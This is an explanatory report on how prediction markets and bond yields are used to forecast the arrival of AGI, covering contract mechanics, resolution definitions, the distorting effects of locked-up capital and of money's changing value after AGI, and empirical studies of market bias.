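# Market designs for forecasting the arrival of AGI over long horizons

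## How a prediction market puts a price on the arrival of AGI

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as the result of an election or the next move in interest rates. A contract's price rises as the event becomes more likely, so the price serves as a continually updated forecast. Several markets now offer contracts on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. These contracts may take years to pay out, whereas election contracts usually pay out within months. Traders also disagree about what AGI is. The long wait discourages trading and distorts prices, and market designers have proposed several remedies.

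### One small trade

The basic instrument is the binary contract. A YES contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO contract does the reverse. If YES on "AGI before 2031" costs 60 cents, someone who puts the chance at 70% might buy 100 YES contracts for $60, while a doubter buys 100 NO contracts for $40. The market then holds the $100 it will owe to one of them, so neither has to trust the other to pay. Polymarket, one of the largest venues, uses the same prices to describe the first trade in a new market. A 60-cent bid for YES is matched with a 40-cent bid for NO, and the combined dollar becomes one contract of each kind.

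The market holds the two traders' money as collateral until resolution, which is the decision, under the contract's written rules, on which side gets paid. A YES decision pays the believer $100, for a gain of $40, and a NO decision pays the doubter $100, for a gain of $60.

Neither has to wait that long. If YES climbs to 75 cents in 2028, the believer can sell the 100 YES contracts for $75, a profit of $15. At Interactive Brokers, which also offers such contracts, the believer would exit by buying 100 NO contracts for $25. The exchange then cancels each YES against a NO and pays $1 per pair. The believer has spent $85 in total and receives $100, so the profit is again $15.

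A trader can leave a distant market early by selling, but the sale usually doesn't release the collateral. When the YES holder sells to a newcomer, the original $100 stays in the market and the newcomer waits for it to resolve instead. Before then, collateral is released only when a YES share and a NO share cancel, so traders can't all leave early unless both sides want to.

### Why traders read the price as a probability

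A trader who thinks a YES contract has a 70% chance of paying $1 values it at 70 cents, so buying 100 of them at 60 cents each brings an expected profit of $10 by that trader's estimate. At that price, anyone who puts the chance above 60% has a reason to buy YES, and anyone who puts it below 60% has a reason to buy NO. Their orders move the price until the money on the two sides balances. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives the usual interpretation, that YES at 70 cents and NO at 30 cents mean a 70% chance, even if no individual trader holds that opinion.

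A prediction market's price is appealing because anyone who knows better than the market can profit by trading, and their trades make the price more accurate. For this reason, *Prediction Market FAQ*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advises readers to trust a prediction market over any expert when they cannot tell which experts to trust.

The argument depends on three unstated assumptions: that a dollar in 2031 is worth as much as a dollar now, that a dollar is worth as much in a world with AGI as in one without it, and that well-informed people can and will put up enough money to move the price. These simplifications are harmless for a contract on next week's election, but all three are doubtful for AGI.

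### Order books and displayed prices

Most real-money venues match traders through an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest bid for YES is 71 cents, for 75,000 contracts, and the lowest offer is 74 cents, for 5,010 contracts. Someone who wants to trade immediately pays 74 cents to buy or accepts 71 cents to sell. The 3-cent difference, called the spread, is the cost of trading immediately. An order to buy more than 5,010 contracts would use up the lowest offer and have to fill the rest at higher prices. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves appreciably. One book serves both sides of the contract because, as Kalshi's *Orderbook Responses* explains, a bid for YES at 71 cents is the same as an offer of NO at 29 cents.

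An automated market maker uses a formula to quote a price at all times and trades with anyone from a funded pool, so it does not need standing offers from other traders. It raises the price of YES as people buy YES and lowers it as they buy NO. Manifold, a play-money platform, combines a market maker with standing offers, filling each trade from the offers first and then from the market maker.

Polymarket displays a contract's percentage as the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, unless the spread exceeds 10 cents, in which case it shows the price of the last trade. In November 2026, one contract in its market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* was displayed at 65.5%. YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 for a certain return of $1. The displayed figure was halfway between the 68.3-cent offer for YES and the 62.7-cent bid implied by the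 NO price. In a quiet market on a date years away, the displayed percentage may be the midpoint between a bid and an offer that nobody wants to accept, or the price of an old trade.

### The venues

Kalshi is an American exchange that takes dollars. To launch a new contract, Kalshi itself certifies that the contract complies with the law and then lists it. *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification*, which Kalshi filed in 2024 with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, shows this process.

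Polymarket runs on a blockchain, takes digital dollars, and usually resolves markets differently from an ordinary exchange. According to Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, others have a set period to dispute it, and an outside system called UMA decides disputed cases.

Interactive Brokers' prediction-market subsidiary, ForecastEx, was scheduled to open for trading on July 8, 2024 (Interactive Brokers, 2024). It advertises contracts on politics, the economy and the climate. It matters for AGI mainly because Interactive Brokers pays traders while they hold a position, through an "interest-like incentive coupon" on the position's market value. The rate was 3.83% a year in May 2026.

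Manifold uses mana, a play currency that users cannot convert into cash. New users receive 1,000 mana (M1,000) for free and can buy more. Anyone can open a market on any question and then resolves it themselves, though moderators step in in exceptional cases. Manifold holds that competing for prestige and a sense of progress motivates traders enough to produce accurate prices. The stakes are low, but users can easily open markets on odd or distant questions, and many AGI markets exist for that reason.

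Metaculus insists in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market, since its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They enter probabilities, and the site combines them, giving recent entries more weight. Accurate forecasters earn scores, medals and sometimes cash prizes. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions. They can declare a question ambiguous when the facts are unclear, or annul it when one of its assumptions has failed, and in both cases nobody receives a score. A forecast for 2040 ties up no savings, so the cost of waiting does not distort it as it can distort a market price, though forecasters still have to wait until 2040 to learn their scores.

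### What counts as AGI

A contract's price gives the chance that it will pay under its own rules. For AGI, those rules differ so much that two prices may give the chances of very different events. Most contracts depend on a company's announcement, the result of a demanding test, or someone's judgment.

Announcements are the easiest to check. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page in a cryptocurrency wallet that carries Kalshi's contracts, gives the rule for the contract closest to the trade above. It pays YES if any company officially announces before January 1, 2031 that it has achieved AGI. The company must use the term itself, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count. Verification relies on a list of news organisations and official filings. The announcement does not have to be true. With enough press coverage, a company could trigger the payout by claiming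 that a mediocre system is AGI, and YES holders could get nothing if a company built AGI but described it in other words. The price therefore reflects beliefs about corporate language as much as beliefs about technology.

The price also depends on whose announcement counts. The narrower contract on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* counts only a statement from OpenAI, which is also the source of verification. Polymarket's version, which Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* reproduces, adds a consensus of credible reporting as a second source of verification. In June 2026 the contract on any company before 2030 stood at 71%, while Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* showed OpenAI alone at 46% for the same deadline. Taken at face value, the 25-point gap is the probability that another company claims AGI before 2030 and OpenAI does not.

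Some markets define AGI by a test of the technology itself. The best-known example is a Metaculus question that Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies into a market. It requires a single system that meets several criteria, among them reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which; in an adversarial one, the judges do their best to catch the machine. Somebody has to run the test, and that may not happen. Manifold's *AGI When?* also relies on a high-quality Turing test, with criteria "still in draft form", and its traders have argued at length about who would run one. One trader thought that no tests were planned. Another pointed to a public wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which seemed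 to commit its organisers to a test in 2029, but doubted that any developer would train a system to lie well enough to pass. A price under such rules combines the chance that a capable system exists with the chance that someone gives it the required test.

The same market shows that details that seem clerical can matter a lot. It offers one answer for each year up to 2049, and a trader who had bet heavily on "after 2025" feared losing everything if the right answer was 2051. Other users replied that "2049" meant 2049 or later. Someone else noticed that the headline gave 2031 as the expected year, although the prices for 2025 to 2029 already added up to 62%. The headline was an average of the years weighted by their probabilities, so a tail of late dates pulled it well past the median.

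A test for AGI can also be too demanding. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls one Metaculus question only a rough proxy for AGI's arrival date, since on some definitions AGI might come before the question resolves. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, have the opposite concern. They give a 76% chance that the system that meets Metaculus's criteria will not deserve to be called AGI.

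That last market resolves by a verdict, namely whether its creator "feel[s] comfortable" calling the system AGI. Verdicts avoid the rigidity of tests and the self-interest of announcements, but they require traders to forecast one person's future judgement, and over a long horizon that person may not be around to give it. After the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, a user asked the traders whether the market and its sister markets should follow the Turing-test market instead, which would have changed their bets from one person's opinion to the result of a test.

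Careful wording reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria" to the reader's detriment. A contract on AGI is more vulnerable to this than most, because the meaning of "AGI" may change before the deadline.

### What goes wrong when the date is far away

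Even a perfectly worded contract would have problems if it took years to resolve, most obviously that it locks up traders' capital. The believer's expected profit is $10, but $60 in a deposit at 4% a year would earn about as much by 2031, with no risk. The burden also falls unevenly. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a 2024 essay by a developer of the play-money platform PlayMoney, notes that in a market trading at 2%, the NO side must put up about fifty times as much money as the YES side, so the people best placed to correct a silly price must lock up the most money to do it.

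Another fault is that both contracts promise a dollar, but that dollar may be worth less to traders who bet on AGI than to those who bet against it. Traders who bet on AGI win only if it arrives. If it brings great abundance, an extra $100 may hardly matter to them, and if it brings catastrophe, there may be nobody to collect. Traders who bet against AGI collect their winnings in a world much like the present one.

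Thin trading is partly a result of these two faults, and it also perpetuates itself, because a market with few offers has a wide spread, which discourages other traders. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* found a Kalshi market resolving in 2030 with volume of only a few thousand. That example is somewhat dated, since by June 2026 Solflare listed more than $800,000 of trading on the OpenAI contracts. But the case for trusting a price still depends mostly on how many informed people can afford to correct it, and total volume is a poor measure of that.

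Long-term markets also give slow feedback. In a market that settles weekly, bad forecasters soon lose money and good ones gain influence. In a market on 2031, this takes years, and in the meantime the surest way to profit is to guess what other traders will think next. Manifold users call a market that never resolves and trades only on popularity a "stonk", and the PlayMoney developer argues that distant markets come to resemble stonks. A good record on short-term questions offers some reassurance, though it is unclear how much. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how that success declines on other kinds of questions.

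Finally, the exchange has to stay in business until the contract settles. Built In's *What Is Kalshi* says roughly 90% of Kalshi's revenue comes from sports. The 2026 article *CFTC Rethinks Rulebook for Prediction Market Era* describes planned changes to the federal rules and an unresolved dispute over whether states may also regulate event contracts. If states win that power and use it against sports contracts, an exchange like Kalshi could lose most of its revenue long before a contract on AGI settles.

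The proposed designs divide up these faults roughly as follows:

- Interest on stakes, or stakes that stay invested in other assets, compensates traders for locked capital.
- Loans of mana against open positions release locked capital on a play-money platform.
- Subsidised automated market makers counter thin trading by ensuring that there is always someone, or something, to trade with.
- Linked contracts on several arrival dates economise on locked capital and pool thin trading.
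- Contracts that settle on a later forecast or a nearer event speed up the feedback and shorten the wait for money.
- Bets that one side pays in advance deal with payouts of doubtful worth, by giving the believer money while it is still useful.

Conditional markets serve a different purpose, which is to price the effects of AGI or of a policy towards it. Trades count only if a stated condition comes true and are otherwise refunded. These markets can have every fault on the list. None of the designs directly addresses the risk that the exchange will close, though a trader whose contract settles in a year needs it to last only that long.

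## How locked-up money distorts distant prices

A trader who locks money in a contract gives up interest, which depends on the rate and the length of the wait. The discount factor (D) combines the two into the value today of a sure $1 paid at resolution. At 4% a year for five years, D is 1 ÷ 1.04⁵, or 0.82, because 82 cents in the bank grows to a dollar in that time. Someone who only wants to make money should therefore not pay 90 cents for a five-year contract, even one that is certain to pay out.

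### The no-trade band

Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI within five years at 30%. A YES contract will pay this trader 30 cents on average, but only after five years, so today it is worth 0.30 × D, or 24.7 cents. A NO contract has a 70% chance of paying, so it is worth 0.70 × D, or 57.5 cents, which is its price when YES trades at 42.5 cents. The trader will buy YES below 24.7 cents, buy NO when YES is above 42.5 cents, and leave the money in the bank when YES is in the no-trade band between those two prices.

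For any belief p, the band runs from pD to 1 − D(1 − p), so it is always 1 − D wide, which is 17.8 cents here. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the same result by fixing the price instead of the belief and working out which beliefs keep people out of the market.

If the trader's money could earn 10% a year elsewhere, D falls to 0.62 and the band runs from 18.6 to 56.5 cents. A price of 50 cents would then look badly wrong to this trader but not be worth correcting. The best forecasters may have the widest bands, because a skilled trader might well expect to earn 10% elsewhere. Page and Clemen point out that someone who earns 2% per bet needs only five bets to make a little over 10%, and money in a distant contract is not available for those bets.

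The band distorts the prices of unlikely events most. A trader who thinks an event has a 2% chance of happening within five years values NO at 0.98 × D, or 80.5 cents, even at the 4% rate. YES can trade at 19 cents, more than nine times the trader's estimate, before NO becomes cheap enough to buy. At a 10% rate, YES can reach 39 cents. Somebody still has to want YES at these prices, perhaps for fun or to make a headline, but within the band the traders who would normally bet against them have no financial reason to.

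The band also limits who can trade with whom. A new contract needs a YES buyer and a NO buyer, who together lock up a dollar. Both can expect to earn more than bank interest only if their estimates of the chance of AGI differ by more than the interest on that dollar. Over five years, that means a gap of more than 21.7 percentage points at 4% annual interest, or 61 points at 10%. If interest is 4% and nobody in the market puts the chance of AGI above 20%, nobody will pay more than 16.4 cents for YES. Even someone certain that AGI won't come will buy NO only once YES costs at least 17.8 cents, so the two sides won't trade.

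The arithmetic assumes that the market pays no interest and that traders hold their contracts to resolution. A trader who expects other people to correct a price within months gives up less interest and can profit inside the band. But those other people have to make the same calculation before they buy. Existing holders need no new collateral to sell, so these sales can continue between people who disagree by much less than 21.7 points.

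### Why the pull is towards 50%

Locking up money distorts the price as well as thinning the market, because it deters one side more than the other. When a contract's price is far from 50 cents, the two sides put up different sums. Take an event two years away with a true chance of 20%, and a bank that will pay 8.2% over those two years. If YES slips to 18 cents, a buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, a return of 11.1%, which is more than the bank pays. If YES rises to 22 cents, correcting it means buying NO at 78 cents, and the expected profit of 2 cents is a return of only 2.6%. Traders will therefore correct the low price but not the high one.

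Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) models this imbalance formally, and Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) restates the equations. The model's traders dislike risk. Each trader subtracts 1 − D from the possible winnings to allow for lost interest, then buys more contracts the further the resulting odds are from the odds they believe in. In the two-year example, 1 − D is 7.5 cents. With YES at 20 cents, a YES buyer's winnings fall from 80 cents to 72.5 and a NO buyer's from 20 cents to 12.5. The deduction takes less than a tenth of the YES buyer's winnings but more than a third of the NO buyer's, so NO buyers cut back more and the price of YES rises. When YES is priced high, YES buyers lose the larger share and its price falls.

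In Antweiler's model, traders stay out of the market if their beliefs fall within the no-trade band. The model also determines how much everyone else trades, and hence the price. Maresca extended it to traders who could also invest in shares with an expected return of 10% a year. In that version, a contract on an event two years away with a true chance of 5% was priced at about 11.5 cents. With only four days to wait, this overpricing almost disappeared.

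Page and Clemen derive the same pull towards 50% with traders who don't mind risk. Suppose YES costs 80 cents and a dollar invested elsewhere would earn 10 cents over the life of the contract. Buying YES then makes sense only to people who put the chance above 88%, and buying NO only to those who put it below 78%. People between those figures don't trade. That range extends eight points above the price and only two below it, so if beliefs cluster in the usual way around a single peak, more buyers than sellers drop out and the price falls. Page and Clemen's proof doesn't cover every case in which opinion divides into two camps, as it may about AGI.

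### What happened on real exchanges

To test this, Page and Clemen collected 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. The gaps between price and payout rate were wider in political markets, where the rates were 10.9% and 92.8%.

Those figures combine trades at all distances from expiry. When Page and Clemen split the trades at 100 days before expiry, they found a stronger bias in the more distant prices, in both political and non-political markets. They also fitted a curve in which the bias grows with each day left. Its rounded, published coefficients imply that an 80-cent contract wins about 84% of the time just before expiry, 86% at 100 days and 89% at 200 days. The trend can't continue indefinitely. Maresca extended the curve to two years and got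 implausible biases of more than 30 points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%.

Ordinary interest rates are too low to explain the Intrade prices. A trader who knew that an 80-cent contract had an 87.4% chance of paying out could expect to make 9% on it, and the markets in the sample lasted 205 days on average. Page and Clemen tested a crude rule on the later half of their data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below. It earned 9.55% on average. Traders would have needed a discount rate of 25% to make the rule worthless. Some may have had a rate that high, particularly if they enjoyed betting and wanted their money back to bet again, but probably not all of them did.

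If savings earn 5%, nobody should pay more than 95 cents for a contract that pays at most $1 in a year or more. Intrade's traders did, and prices near 0 and $1 were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suspect that the few people still trading at such prices wanted to gamble or to influence the displayed price. Such trading is another reason the no-trade band is a poor guide to where a price will settle, though the band does show which mistakes a patient investor has no reason to correct.

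Newer exchanges show the same drift. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and calculated a slope for each group of contracts. A slope of 1 means prices match how often events happen, and a higher slope means prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. With a slope of 1.32 and no other bias, an 80-cent contract would win about 86% of the time.

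None of this evidence covers horizons as long as those of most AGI contracts. The longest market in the Intrade sample ran for 649 days, and Le puts everything more than a month away into a single group.

### The price of a near-certain dollar

For months, NO contracts in Polymarket's market "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance of his return if the price is read as a probability. Gebele and Matthes (2026) offer another explanation in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. A trader who put $1,000 into NO at 96 cents would make about 4.2% at settlement, after tying up the money for most of the year. That return is close to ordinary interest, so NO could have traded at 96 cents even if traders had no doubt about the outcome.

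Gebele and Matthes set a contract's price equal to its probability of paying multiplied by D. D accounts for lost interest, the risk that the platform fails or settles a market wrongly, and the inconvenience of not having the money to hand. A contract may cost 96 cents because of D or because it might lose. To separate the two, they looked for contracts that hardly anyone doubted would pay.

Gebele and Matthes started with all 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025. They kept markets that were open for at least two weeks and in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days running, and they dropped any that later reversed sharply. For their main estimates, they also left out markets whose linked outcomes let traders recover some money early. They then took the highest prices for each length of wait. These contracts should carry the least doubt (one was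 on whether the Earth is flat), so their shortfall from $1 should be mostly a discount for the wait. They convert the shortfall into a yearly return for whoever buys and waits, and call it the annualised settlement wedge.

The wedge was positive at every horizon. They then used it to correct the prices of near-certain contracts. Before the correction, each extra 100 days of waiting put these contracts another 1.7 cents below what they eventually paid. Three versions of the correction, using stricter or looser definitions of a "highest price", reduced that slope by different amounts:

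| Prices used to estimate the discount | Average wedge, per year | Cut in the slope | Cut on held-out events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest at each horizon | 3.06% | 48% | 56% |
| The level that 0.1% of prices exceed | 4.36% | 60% | 67% |
| The level that 0.5% of prices exceed | 6.89% | 88% | 93% |

For the last column, Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from four-fifths of the events and applied it to the remaining fifth, so the cuts don't come merely from testing the discount on the same events used to estimate it.

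The 48% figure is safer to rely on because the method counts any real doubt about a contract as discount, and a looser definition includes more doubt. The highest price may also be an old quote that nobody would honour. Dropping the markets that reversed is more worrying. Distant favourites have more time to reverse, so excluding those that did could itself make distant favourites look underpriced.

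The wedge moves only loosely with interest rates elsewhere, which suggests that lost interest is not the main part of it. Its correlation with rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, was about 0.37 over the whole period, and its correlation with US Treasury yields was weak.

Gebele and Matthes also found that winning contracts traded at a tiny discount after the outcome was clear. In a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Kostyantynivka by the end of August 2025, the answer was clear some hours before Polymarket settled the contracts. In those hours, holders of the winning side could sell for 99.9 cents to get their cash at once. The most active buyers in such trades earned a median return of 6.22% a year. But 99.9 cents is the highest price below $1 that the order book allows, so the return partly reflects the minimum price step.

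### Designs that shrink the discount

Comparing types of market gives better evidence that locked-up money affects prices. When a Polymarket question has several rival outcomes, a trader who holds NO on more than one of them can often turn part of the holding into cash before resolution. Gebele and Matthes calculate that this spreads the discount on a single contract across the whole set. At 4% annual interest, a lone contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth 96.2 cents. In a question with eight outcomes, seven equally certain NO contracts would average 99.4 or 99.5 cents.

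Actual prices followed this order. Near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 in linked markets than in ordinary ones, and closer in events with six to eight outcomes than in events with three to five. Fees on trading and conversion make the match less exact. The result shows that prices improve when traders can get their money out, but it doesn't prove that waiting caused the original discount, because conversion also lets traders profit immediately when gamblers have bid up several long shots together.

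Kalshi pays interest on open positions, and its near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 than Polymarket's at most horizons. Their prices also depended less on the length of the wait. Interest would have these effects, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees, subjects, liquidity and ways of settling disputes, and Gebele and Matthes don't claim to have isolated the effect of interest.

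Polymarket's history does not settle the matter either. The company began paying 4% on selected long-running markets in 2025, but by then the contracts used in the estimates had changed. Their median time left to run was about 144 days before the 2024 US election and about 38 days after the payments began. A before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of the payments with the effect of shorter waits.

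### Correcting a price in the middle

Dividing a distant price by D gives the right probability only for a contract that is nearly certain to pay. The 60-cent contract on AGI before 2031 has four years to run and a D of 0.85. Dividing the YES price of 60 cents by D gives a 70% chance of YES, and dividing the NO price of 40 cents gives a 47% chance of NO, for a total of 117%.

The sums fail because traders can cancel a YES and a NO for $1 at any time, not just at resolution, so if one side trades at a discount, the other must trade at an equal premium. In the market on Jesus's return, NO traded at 96 cents and YES at 4 cents. For the AGI contract, D can establish only a range, because people who put the chance between 53% and 70% gain nothing by trading at 60 cents. Choosing a number within that range requires some idea of who is in the market and how much money they have.

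### Other reasons for the same bias

Bettors at racecourses have long overpaid for outsiders and underpaid for favourites. This favourite-longshot bias pushes prices towards 50%, as locked-up money does, so the direction of an error doesn't reveal its cause. The time until a contract pays out is more helpful. A trader whose money is locked up for a few days forgoes almost no interest, so lock-up is unlikely to explain a large error in a contract that short.

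Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts over the ten days before closing. At 4% annual interest, tying up a dollar for ten days costs about a tenth of a cent. Yet people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. This bias was about as strong ten days out as on the final day. They reproduced it in a model that assumed modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overrate small chances. A contract on AGI presumably starts with some of this bias, and the long wait adds to it.

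Differences between subjects also suggest that forgone interest is not the only cause of the distortion. At more than a month from closing, Le found slopes of 1.73 for politics, 1.37 for weather and 0.96 for entertainment, where prices were not pulled towards 50%. Political prices were too close to 50% even in the last hour. Locking up a dollar for a given time costs the same whatever the subject, although some subjects may have more very long contracts. Le has no separate category for technology, so it is unclear where AGI would fall.

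Distant events are also harder to forecast. Gebele and Matthes measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for prices more than 180 days away. Correcting for the discount lowered the second figure only to 0.106, so nearly all the extra error remained, as it would if traders didn't know what was going to happen.

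Ignorance doesn't necessarily bias prices, though. If traders judged their own uncertainty well, 80-cent contracts would win 80% of the time however distant the resolution date, but fewer distant contracts would reach that price. Ignorance can cause the bias only if it affects how people bet, for instance by making them fall back on even odds or disagree more widely. Page and Clemen accept that prices may improve as the date approaches partly because traders have better information. When Maresca simulated markets in which AI traders had equally good information at both horizons, moving resolution from four days to two years away added 0.72 percentage points of error, about an eighth of the 6 points the extended Antweiler model predicted.

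## Why winnings paid after AGI may be worth more or less

Full interest on every stake compensates traders for waiting, but it can't correct for a change in what money is worth by the time they collect. YES holders collect only in a world with AGI, and NO holders only in a world without it. If a dollar is worth more in one of those worlds than in the other, the price will differ from the probability of AGI.

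### How the value of money moves the price

Let λ be the value of a dollar in a world with AGI, as a multiple of its value in a world without it. Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI at 40% and thinks a dollar would be worth half as much afterwards, so λ is 0.5. Buying YES at 25 cents brings a gain of 75 cents with AGI and a loss of 25 cents without it. The expected gain is worth 0.40 × 0.5 × 75, or 15 cents, and the expected loss is 0.60 × 25, also 15 cents. The trader therefore breaks even at 25 cents and would rather buy NO if YES cost more.

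For a trader who believes AGI will arrive with probability p, the break-even price is λp ÷ (λp + 1 − p), where λ is the value of a dollar if AGI arrives relative to a dollar if it doesn't. If most traders share the same p and λ, the market price settles near it. Multiplying the odds by λ gives the same answer more quickly. For example, a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, and a λ of 0.5 halves them to 1 to 3, or 25%. Interest adds the same percentage to a stake whether or not AGI arrives, so it doesn't change the break-even price.

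| λ | A story that would support it | Price if traders believe 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Abundance: AGI makes the trader four times as rich | 14 cents |
| 0.5 | Extinction: AGI has an even chance of killing everyone, and otherwise money keeps its value | 25 cents |
| 2 | Lost wages: AGI leaves the trader with half as much to live on | 57 cents |

The first and last rows assume that each doubling of spending halves the value of another dollar, a common assumption in economics. Even under that assumption, someone whose income grew by 30% a year instead of 1.8% would need almost three years to reach a λ of 0.5 and almost six to reach 0.25. A contract that pays on the day AGI arrives would pay before most of that growth, though people who are sure they will soon be rich may value a dollar less right away.

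The possibility of extinction lowers the price only slightly unless the risk is high. Winnings are worthless to traders who don't survive, so λ is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of money to survivors. A 15% chance of extinction would by itself lower the price from 40 cents to 36.

If people lose their wages to AGI, YES contracts work as insurance because they pay out when that income is gone. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an AI that takes over human labour and benefits households according to their wealth. Saving more before it arrives gives a household a larger share of income afterwards, so households compete to save. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* suggests that money might also gain value because AGI could lengthen lives, leaving people with more years for their savings to cover.

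Traders can have different values of λ. Someone with a portfolio of AI shares might have a λ of 0.25, and a translator with no savings might have a λ of 2. If both put the chance of AGI at 40%, they could still trade at any price between 14 and 57 cents. The trade would be sensible insurance for the translator, but an onlooker would learn little about the chance of AGI from the price.

### Reading timelines from interest rates

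Bond investors face the same problem with far more money. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis) that bond prices did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI within 30 years. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect such AI to make them much richer or to kill them have little or no reason to save, so fewer people want to lend and real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

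Under the standard rule behind this argument, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the product of expected growth and a multiplier that rises with their preference for steady spending. If impatience is 1% and the multiplier is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

Chow and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty about timing. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then rising in steps to 4%. On arrival, it had a 15% chance of ending the world and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. The model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Because the model predicts too high a rate even without AI, they put more weight on the three-point gap between the two predictions than on the predicted rate itself.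 An even chance of arrival within five years would have added 13 points. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or bond markets were badly wrong.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) supports the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds and with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. That evidence comes from ordinary variation in growth, so it is a weak guide to how people would behave before a jump to 30% growth.

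The argument also holds only if λ is below 1. A safe bond pays whether or not AGI arrives, so the prospect of AGI multiplies its value by λp + 1 − p, the denominator of the contract formula. For a 30-year bond with a 40% chance of AGI before it matures, a λ of 0.25 lowers the bond's value by 30% and raises its annual yield by about 1.2 percentage points. A λ of 2 raises its value by 40% and lowers the yield by about 1.1 points. Low yields are therefore evidence against an imminent AGI that would make most investors rich or kill them, but not against one that would make them poor.

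### Whether a correct bettor can enjoy the gain

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, accepts that money will be nearly worthless after transformative AI and concludes that bond prices can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Jakob imagines a machine that pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The payout is useless to the machine's last owner, so nobody should buy it from the previous owner, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier sale. Similarly, a bet on rising interest rates helps the bettor only if rates rise early enough to leave time to spend the profit. Jakob thinks this would require tens of millions of people to save less, since even the richest investors can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of capital. Jakob therefore expects an informed investor to take more holidays instead of betting on rates.

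A trader who expects AGI can sell an AGI contract early and spend the money before AGI arrives, but someone has to hold the contract until it pays out, and that person must value money received after AGI.

Chow and colleagues had already considered part of this objection, accepting that a bet on rising rates would fail if hostile AI took over before the market reacted. They argued that expecting this means believing both that the takeover would be extremely sudden and that market prices would be very slow to reflect the risk. They also recommended borrowing, which works whether or not the market ever corrects. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5. Prepaid bets apply the same idea to forecasts.

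Several commenters on Jakob's post thought a bettor could profit before AGI arrives. Maresca reversed the backward reasoning, arguing that if savers are certain to react one day before AGI, investors should bet two days before and others three days before, so rates will rise early. Joel Becker pointed out that bettors can place their bets and then tell everyone why. Carl Shulman replied that investors had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI by foreseeing AI progress. He said many investors he knew expected transformative AI soon and held AI shares, partly because they thought property might still matter afterwards.

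Jakob agreed that money would probably keep some value, but objected that this weakens Chow and colleagues' argument. If extra money still matters after AGI, savers have less reason to stop saving, and rates have less reason to rise. This is true, but at an intermediate λ such as 0.25, savers would still cut back noticeably, and an investor who expected to multiply a stake tenfold would still want to bet. Jakob's argument is strongest when λ is close to zero. According to another commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, Chow and colleagues have since added a caveat about the value of money to their paper. The commenter still counts low rates as some evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

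### How bond yields have reacted to AI news

Later evidence goes against the prediction that AI progress raises interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier. Around the other 13, yields did not change significantly. Dropping any two or three releases does not change the direction of the pattern, but sometimes makes it statistically insignificant.

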